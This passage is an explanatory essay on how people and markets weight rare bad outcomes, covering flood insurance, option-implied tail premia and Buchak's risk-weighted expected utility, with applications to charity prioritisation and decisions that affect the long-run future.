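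One explanation is that people treat a small enough probability as zero. On a $250,000 house with the average risk in Collier and colleagues' data, expected flood damage is about $675 a year. Someone with linear utility who treated the chance of a flood as 3.3% would pay about $1,675 for full cover, while someone who treated it as zero would pay nothing. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people might either overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. If some people do each, those who overweight the chance of a flood will buy the policies, and studies of policyholders will exaggerate how much weight most people give to a flood.

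Experience has the same effect, because people tend to underweight rare events they have never seen. A homeowner with a 1.33% annual flood risk has a 67% chance of going thirty years without one.

Other explanations don't involve psychological weights. A household that expects disaster relief, or that could walk away from its mortgage, has less reason to insure because it would not bear the whole loss. Some people wrongly believe that their ordinary home policy covers floods. Cookson and colleagues found that underinsurance also differs greatly between insurers, even among similar customers. *Economics of Property Insurance* (Jung and Jung, 2025) models insurers as setting contract terms in response to both the property's risk and the household's preferences. The amount of cover people have is therefore not a simple measure of what they fear.

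### What option prices reveal

Financial markets set prices for protection against falls of different sizes. A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, called the strike, so it pays out when the market ends below that price.

Suppose a stock index stands at 100. Buying a put with a strike of 90 and selling one with a strike of 89 pays $1 if the index ends the month at 89 or lower, and nothing if it ends at 90 or higher. The net cost of the two puts is therefore roughly today's price for $1 paid only if the market falls by more than 10% that month. Other pairs of strikes give the prices for other ranges.

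Comparing these prices with how often each range occurs shows how much each range contributes to the equity premium, which is the average return on shares above the return on safe assets. If the $1 costs 5 cents but such months occur only 2% of the time, the price exceeds the probability by 3 percentage points. If the market loses 15% on average in those months, they contribute 3% × 15% = 0.45 percentage points a month to the premium, or about 5.4 a year.

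A price above the probability isn't proof of overweighting, because money is worth more to people who have just lost some. For an investor with logarithmic utility and all their wealth in shares, a 15% loss makes an extra dollar about 18% more valuable. That would raise the price from 2 cents to about 2.4. A relative risk aversion between 5 and 6 would raise it to 5 cents, even if the investor didn't distort any probability.

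### Which falls investors are paid for

Bollerslev and Todorov (2010), in *Tails, Fears and Risk Premia*, compared option prices with the actual frequency of sudden jumps in the S&P 500 index of US shares from 1990 to mid-2007. Large jumps are too rare to count reliably, so they estimated their frequency from that of medium-sized jumps. They found that sudden large rises and falls were about equally common. But option prices implied several times as much variation from large falls as from large rises.

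The 2010 draft of *Tails, Fears and Risk Premia* concludes that compensation for rare events makes up a large share of the equity premium and more than half of the variance risk premium, which is the extra amount investors pay for protection against volatile markets. The draft puts the equity portion at "close to five percent", which is a large share only if it means percentage points a year. The published version (2011) reports the same main findings.

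Beason and Schreindorfer (2022), in *Dissecting the Equity Premium*, looked at monthly returns instead of sudden jumps. They attribute 80% of the average US equity premium to months when the market fell by more than 10%, but very little to months when it fell by more than 30%. By this measure, investors are mainly paid for bearing falls of 10% to 30%, which are bad but not catastrophic.

That is hard to reconcile with a mean–variance model, in which each range of returns adds to the premium roughly in proportion to how much it adds to the variance. If monthly returns followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, falls of more than 10% would account for only about 13% of the variance, and so of the premium. Real returns have a fatter downside tail, but not nearly fat enough to raise the share to 80%.

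Rare-disaster models have the opposite problem. Economists developed them to show how investors' fear of an economic collapse could explain the size of the equity premium, so most of the premium in these models comes from extreme falls. One possible defense is that a depression might unfold over many months, none of them worse than −30%. But Beason and Schreindorfer find that other well-known models also divide the premium incorrectly, because they underprice the risk of market tail events. *A Decomposition of Conditional Risk Premia and Implications for Representative Agent Models* (Chabi-Yo and Loudis, 2021) splits the premium by a different method and also finds that prominent models do not match the data.

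Prospect theory can fit some of these prices. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory and the Variance Premium* (2014), Baele, Driessen and colleagues fitted it to S&P 500 options and returns from 1996 to 2010. Loss aversion accounted for the equity premium, while distorted probabilities accounted for the variance premium and the high price of puts. They estimated the weighting parameter at 0.79, which gives a 2% chance of the worst outcome a weight of about 4.4%. Tversky and Kahneman's data on gains gave an estimate of 0.61, which would raise that weight to 8.1%. Investors therefore seem to distort probabilities less than students do, but the 0.79 estimate depends on option prices from a period when puts were unusually expensive.

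### Options built out of shares

All these studies assume that option prices reflect what the typical investor in shares would pay. In *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium*, Dew-Becker and Giglio (2025) question this assumption by comparing real options with synthetic ones. A synthetic put is a trading rule that imitates a put by betting against the market, increasing the bet as the market falls and reducing it as the market rises. Its returns depend only on share prices, so Dew-Becker and Giglio could calculate them back to 1926, long before index options existed.

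If investors became much more averse to risk as the market fell, they would demand higher returns for holding shares afterwards. Prices would then tend to rebound, and the synthetic put would lose money because its holder would be betting against the market just before prices recovered. Its average return would be lower than its ordinary exposure to the market could explain, a shortfall economists call negative alpha.

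Synthetic puts had an alpha of about zero from 1926 to 2022, while real puts used to have a strongly negative alpha. Dew-Becker and Giglio report this as an information ratio, which is alpha divided by the volatility of the part of the return unrelated to the market. For real puts, the ratio was −0.6 until May 2012 and 0.09 afterwards. In the earlier period, selling real puts paid about as well for its risk as owning the stock market. The alpha of real puts then converged on that of synthetic puts, and most of the change came before the crash of March 2020.

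Dew-Becker and Giglio's explanation is that the market for options used to be partly cut off from the market for shares. Many investors wanted to buy puts and few were able to sell them, so dealers had to sell the rest themselves and charged for the risk. Data on dealers' positions support this. Dealers were heavily exposed to large market moves until around the 2008 financial crisis, but their exposure has since been close to zero or slightly in their favor.

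Dealers' hedging costs also fell. A dealer who has sold puts hedges by selling index futures as the market drops. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Risk Preferences Implied by Synthetic Options* (2023), futures traded up to 20% below the index during the 1987 crash, which made this hedge very expensive. In 2008 the gap was never more than about 5%.

Fear of crashes is a less convincing explanation for the change. Sudden jumps in the market did not become clearly rarer, and returns became more skewed to the downside. If investors had been paying mainly for protection against that skew, the price should have risen.

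### What remains of the tail premium

The equity premium remains, since it comes from share returns, not option prices. Protection against volatility still loses money on average, but its ordinary exposure to the market is now enough to explain the loss, because volatility rises when the market falls.

The correction casts doubt on how Beason and Schreindorfer divided the premium among ranges of returns, because they relied on option prices. If dealers' costs inflated the price of puts, falls of more than 10% probably account for less than eight tenths of the premium. The synthetic options suggest something closer to the mean–variance model, in which investors dislike large falls roughly in proportion to their size. This isn't evidence against ordinary prudence, however, because logarithmic utility would give a synthetic put an information ratio only slightly below zero, which would be very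 hard to detect.

An average of zero is also consistent with strong feelings about crashes. In Dew-Becker and Giglio's model, half of the investors become more pessimistic after a fall and want to buy puts, while the other half become less pessimistic and are willing to sell them. Their effects on share prices cancel out. Options are expensive in the model only when the second group can't sell them, and the price then reflects what the most worried investors will pay. So the high prices before 2012 may be decent evidence that some people will pay a lot to protect themselves against a crash, but poor evidence about the typical investor.

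The synthetic options protect an investor only if the market falls gradually enough to keep trading. The trading rule worked in every major US crash since 1926, including 1987, but Dew-Becker and Giglio acknowledge that investors may fear an unprecedented disaster in which it would fail. A real put would still pay out if the seller stayed solvent. Some of the old gap between real and synthetic options may therefore have paid for protection against such a disaster, although this doesn't explain why the gap closed.

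### Preferences or beliefs

In the example above, $1 in a month with a fall of more than 10% cost 5 cents, although such months occurred 2% of the time. Investors might know the true probability and value a dollar two and a half times as much in those months, or they might value it no more than usual but believe the probability is 5%. The price depends only on the product of the believed probability and the value of a dollar, so Dew-Becker and Giglio don't try to separate the two, and count any mistaken beliefs as part of the preferences they measure.

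Insurance data also can't show whether households overweight the chance of a claim or overestimate it. Barseghyan and colleagues point out that a household that overweights a 5% chance makes the same choices as one that thinks the chance is 11%. A few drivers may know they are careless and be right to expect the higher figure, but households on average can't be, because they can't all be riskier than average. Experimenters avoid this problem by stating the odds. An insurer could do something similar by telling a random half of its customers their estimated claim rate before they choose a deductible. If those customers chose the same deductibles as the other half, misperception would be a less likely explanation.

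No reliable figure exists for the probability of a market collapse. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 38% chance of never appearing in the 97 years from 1926 to 2022. If it never appeared, investors who paid a fair price for protection against it would seem to have overpaid every year. Bollerslev and Todorov try to address this problem by estimating the frequency of large jumps from medium-sized ones, but their method works only if the largest crashes follow the same pattern as the smaller ones.

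## Whether weighting the worst outcome more can be rational

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that rational people may give the worst outcome more weight than its probability, even if they know the odds and have thought the matter through. Her argument could justify the choice of a household that knows it has a 5% chance of making a claim and still pays $75 for cover that reduces its losses by $25 on average. The purchase looks mistaken, and under expected utility theory it is rational only if the household has an implausibly curved utility function.

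### The risk function

Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* describes two people who would each rather have $50 than a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Alice needs $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory explains both choices with a concave utility curve, which fits Alice's reasons but not Bob's.

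Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, represents Bob's caution with a "risk function", r, which replaces w in Quiggin's rank-dependent formula. An option's value is the utility of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well. If utility is linear and r(p) = p², the coin flip is worth $25. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) gives the example of a trip to the beach with a utility of 2 in cold weather (probability 0.2), 3 in warm weather (0.4) and 6 in hot weather (0.4). The trip guarantees 2, with a 0.8 chance of at least 1 more and a 0.4 chance of another 3. Its expected utility is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4. With r(p) = p², its value falls to 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12. She calls people with a convex risk function "risk-avoidant", because "risk-averse" also covers people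 like Alice.

Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, says that Buchak's theory is formally identical to Quiggin's but normative, meaning that it concerns how people may rationally choose. Buchak's theory also uses a person's own probabilities, while Quiggin's takes the probabilities as given.

A person can know how much they want each outcome, and how likely each one is, without knowing whether to prefer a good chance of a moderate result or a small chance of a great one. Under expected utility theory, everyone must decide by averaging how much they want each outcome, weighted by its probability. Buchak thinks people pursuing a goal sensibly may decide for themselves how to make this trade-off, just as they choose their own goals.

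A person who looks only at the worst outcome ignores improvements to every other outcome, which conflicts with the idea that any chance of something better is a reason to prefer an option. But Easwaran shows that the theory can be extended to put infinite weight on the worst outcome and still respect stochastic dominance.

### The sure-thing principle

The usual objection is that risk-avoidant people can make the common Allais choices, which violate the sure-thing principle. This principle is the statistician Leonard Savage's counterpart to the independence axiom.

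Buchak replies with an example about a coin toss. A person is indifferent between a bet that pays $10 on heads and $150 on tails and one that pays nothing on heads and $170 on tails, so an extra $10 on heads makes up for losing $20 on tails. But the same person refuses that exchange when they start with $100 on heads and $70 on tails. Defenders of expected utility see an inconsistency, because the value of $10 seems to have changed. Buchak answers that the first exchange improves the worse outcome, while the second makes the worse outcome even worse. Someone might likewise approve of taking $20 from the richest person to give $10 to the poorest, but not of taking $20 from the poorest to give $10 to the richest. The analogy is imperfect because both people exist, but only one side of the coin comes up.

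Another of her axioms requires the person in her example to assign heads the same probability whatever it pays. In principle, this separates giving a bad outcome extra weight from overestimating its probability, a distinction that insurance data can't establish.

Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, adds that people tend to stand by their Allais choices after hearing the argument against them, whereas they treat intransitive preferences as mistakes. In a 1968 experiment by Kenneth MacCrimmon, 40% of participants made the Allais choices, but 80% judged the argument for them more logical than the argument for expected utility. In a second version, 50% judged it more logical.

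The philosopher James Joyce thinks loss aversion and a shifting reference point could produce the same choices, and considers both irrational. The evidence on people's reasons is thin. Adam Oliver gave 38 people a health version of the Allais problem, and 14 showed the Allais pattern. Of the seven in that group who explained both choices, two gave reasons that suggest extra weight on bad outcomes, two gave reasons closer to Joyce's account, and three gave a mix of both.

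### Sequences of bets

Joyce also argues that risk-avoidant people will pass up free money. His example is Jacob, who has linear utility and r(p) = p². One bookmaker offers Jacob a 10-cent ticket that pays $1 if an event with probability 0.3 occurs. Jacob values it at 9 cents and declines. A second bookmaker offers to buy an identical ticket from him for 50 cents, which would leave Jacob owing $1 if the event occurs. He wants at least 51 cents, so he declines again. Accepting both offers would have earned him 40 cents whatever happened.

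Buchak answers that Jacob should judge the bets together. If he expects both offers, he will see that accepting both is his best plan and will buy the first ticket. If he doesn't expect the second offer, he ends up worse off, but he never rejects a plan that he can see is better.

This seems a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but planning ahead also removes much of the caution the theory was meant to defend. Suppose Jacob can take an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200. He values one flip at −$25, so he refuses it. He values two flips at −$12.50, three at +$9.38, and a hundred at about $4,150, not far below their mean of $5,000. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that if rational people choose between whole courses of action, Buchak's theory recommends roughly what expected utility theory does. If they don't, she argues, Buchak's theory no longer captures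 a steady attitude to risk.

### A safe million as a gamble

In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) raise a similar problem about single choices. A million dollars is valuable only because it changes how a life is likely to go. That life could still turn out well or badly, so even the "safe" option in the Allais problem is a gamble.

Expected utility theory can replace each complicated prospect with its average utility without changing a lottery's value, but Buchak's theory can't generally do the same with risk-weighted values. For example, a lottery with equal chances of utilities 0, 1 and 2 is worth 5/9 when r(p) = p². If we replace the lower two outcomes with a single outcome at their risk-weighted value of 1/4, the lottery is worth only 4/9. Buchak therefore accepts that her theory applies only to final outcomes, described in enough detail to include everything the person cares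 about.

Thoma and Weisberg recalculate a dollar version of the Allais problem on this basis. They replace the outcomes $0, $1 million and $5 million with bell curves of utility that have averages of 0, 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Value when r(p) = p² | Money as the final outcome | Money as a further gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1: sure million | 1.000 | 0.887 |
| Choice 1: gamble | 0.990 | 0.900 |
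| Choice 2: smaller prize | 0.012 | −0.079 |
| Choice 2: larger prize | 0.020 | −0.073 |

In the last column, the theory recommends the gamble in choice 1, as expected utility does with these numbers. No other power of p that Thoma and Weisberg tried restores the usual pair of choices. With a standard deviation of 0.1, powers between 2.05 and almost 2.9 do restore it, but only if people are almost completely certain that life with the million would be better than the life they expected without it. Thoma and Weisberg also consider p² already extreme, since it means refusing a gamble with equal chances of losing $100 and winning $299.

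Caution about small bets disappears in the same way. Suppose Jacob's finances are already uncertain, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10,000. If he counts that uncertainty, the flip he valued at −$25 is worth about $49.40 to him, almost its mean of $50.

The first of Buchak's two replies is that bell curves are the wrong shape. A million dollars makes a bad life unlikely but still possible, so the distribution of utility for life with the million should have a long left tail, and the one for life without it should have a long right tail. With these shapes, and less extra utility from the larger prize, r(p) = p² does produce the Allais choices. However, her example gives life without the million only a 0.3% chance of a utility above 0.5, compared with 0.6% under the bell curves in the table, and Thoma and Weisberg thought even those curves represented people as too confident.

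Her other reply is that people treat the million as a final outcome because they accept the problem's terms, as they would in any thought experiment. If so, their reasoning is sound and her theory captures it. This defends the Allais choices but helps less with real decisions, where money is nearly always a means to something else. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, find technical and philosophical problems with both replies.

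### Weights that depend on severity

Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk-aversion*, hold that expected utility forbids reasonable preferences and that Buchak's theory doesn't handle risk adequately either. They defend weighted-linear utility, in which an outcome's weight depends on how good it is and not on its rank:

value = Σ pᵢ g(xᵢ) u(xᵢ) / Σ pᵢ g(xᵢ),

where g is larger for worse outcomes. Suppose utility is linear and g(x) = 1/(x + 10), so that each chance of $10 counts three times as much as an equal chance of $50. Lottery A is then worth $40 and B $44.40.

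Under weighted-linear utility, the $10 in A has a weight of 25%, which rises to 40% if the $10 is reduced to nothing. Under Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², the weight is 19% in both cases, because the outcome's rank and probability don't change. Weighted-linear utility therefore comes closer to the idea that extreme outcomes deserve special attention. Like Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, it also satisfies betweenness, which Buchak's theory generally doesn't. But it still violates the sure-thing principle.

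### Which worst case? An example from charity

Someone who accepts that the worst case deserves extra weight must still decide what it is the worst case of. *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a report by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, shows how much this choice matters. It models donations to global health, animal welfare and the prevention of existential catastrophes, which would destroy humanity's future. Some prevention projects have a higher expected value than others but are more likely to achieve nothing or do harm. The table covers projects whose effects would last 10,000 to 100,000 years.

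| What the donor wants to avoid | Result for preventing existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (maximises expected value) | 5 to 100 times as cost-effective as the next-best cause |
| The worst states of the world | Also 5 to 100 times |
| A donation that achieves nothing or does harm | Riskier projects are worse than doing nothing, even with slight aversion |
| Acting on uncertain probabilities | Riskier projects fall sharply; safer ones can remain cost-effective |

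The second and third donors both worry about bad outcomes, but they disagree about the riskier projects. The second wants to prevent a catastrophe because it is among the worst states of the world. The third cares about the difference the donation itself makes, and a donation to a riskier project will probably make none. This donor doesn't have to be very cautious to reject such projects. Suppose someone would give up saving 10 people for certain only for at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000, although a 1% chance would be enough by expected value. Rethink Priorities finds that this person should not fund any of its existential-risk projects, including the safer ones.

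Campaigns against cages for hens did well under nearly every attitude to risk. They came out harmful overall only under the strongest version of weighted-linear utility tested, which gave great weight to the small chance that the campaigns do a lot of harm. All these results depend on very uncertain inputs, including how much shrimp and hens can suffer.

### Risk avoidance and human extinction

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) draws an alarming conclusion from Buchak's theory. Longtermists hold that the most urgent priority is to secure a long and good future for humanity, usually because this has the highest expected value. Pettigrew instead applies Buchak's theory to a model that has four possible futures and measures utility in years of extremely happy human life. The last column gives the weights implied by r(p) = p^1.5.

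| Future | Utility | Probability | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 7 million |

A donor can do nothing, lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or raise it by the same amount through a charity that works towards a peaceful end to humanity. Lowering the probability adds about a billion happy life-years in expectation. But with the weights in the last column, the ranking reverses, so the best option is to make extinction more likely.

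The argument depends mainly on neglecting the very unlikely happy future, and surprisingly little on fear of the miserable one. The weight on the happy future is about 300 times smaller than its probability, while the weight on the miserable future is only one and a half times its probability.

Pettigrew finds that the result holds for any initial probability of extinction, but changing some of his other assumptions overturns it. For example, with r(p) = p^1.5, preventing extinction is better if art, knowledge and other goods make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. He doesn't endorse hastening extinction, and expects many readers to reject the longtermists' theory of value or their consequentialism instead.

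He calls this level of risk aversion moderate and cites evidence that most people are risk averse. But the laboratory findings don't support this risk function. It values a 10% chance of 100 units at about 3 units, whereas Bernheim and Sprenger's participants paid more than double the mean payoff for a 5% chance of a prize. Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains would give the happy future about ten times the weight of the miserable one, so preventing extinction would be the better choice. Nobody should trust that curve at odds of one in ten million, but evidence of ordinary risk aversion can't justify p^1.5 at those odds either.

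### Choosing for other people

Pettigrew extends his argument to donors who aren't risk-avoidant themselves, because their choices affect others. He imagines a climber leading seven companions on one rope. Going on could get them all to the summit or injure them all badly. Five of the eight would take the risk and three wouldn't, but the leader can't consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that cautious people's attitudes deserve extra weight when a decision could cause harm.

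Buchak has proposed a stricter rule, the Risk Principle, under which we should assume the most risk-avoidant reasonable attitude when choosing for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, recounts her example of an acquaintance with either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would leave some pain in either case. Buchak thinks we should apply ice, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. She suggests, as a rough limit, that it is reasonable to care up to five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half.

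Pettigrew thinks this is too strict, because a one-in-a-million chance that someone would refuse a risk could then determine the choice. He would combine the attitudes to risk that people are likely to have, giving extra weight to the cautious ones, and apply the result to everyone's total welfare.

Mogensen objects that this procedure doesn't respect the people affected. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other nothing. Both have the risk function r(p) = p², so each values the flip at 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. But total welfare would rise from 10 to 11 however the coin lands, so Pettigrew's procedure recommends the flip against both their wishes. Discussing a similar case, Pettigrew replies that any plausible theory on which we should maximise total welfare will recommend a guaranteed increase. Mogensen accepts that, but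 points out that respect for people's attitudes to risk then can't be the reason for the choice.

The alternative is to work out what each option is worth to each person and add up the results. This respects both people in the example, but it fails when a decision affects who will exist, because an option has no clear value for someone who might never be born. Mogensen shows that one repaired version of the method can count an option as worse merely because it might add a person with a life worth living. He concludes that respect for risk attitudes may have little bearing on the distant future.

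It matters more in decisions for people who already exist. Here the behavioural findings can replace a default assumption with knowledge of what people want, though they can't show that anyone *should* give bad outcomes extra weight. A planner who guarded only against the longest possible delay would have given Kagan and colleagues' participants wait T, when 84% preferred L. Chapman and colleagues' surveys also suggest that about half of Americans weigh losses less heavily than gains. These findings don't settle what to do for a stranger, since Buchak thinks a sizable cautious minority is reason enough to avoid a risk.

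It is also unclear which of these choices express an attitude worth respecting. MacCrimmon's participants mostly endorsed the reasoning behind the Allais choices when they saw both arguments. In Oprea and Vieider's experiment, by contrast, samples removed participants' insensitivity to likelihood, which may therefore have been a misunderstanding. The household that pays $75 to save $25 may also misunderstand its risk, but if it would still buy the cover after learning its true claim rate, an adviser has reason to respect the choice.
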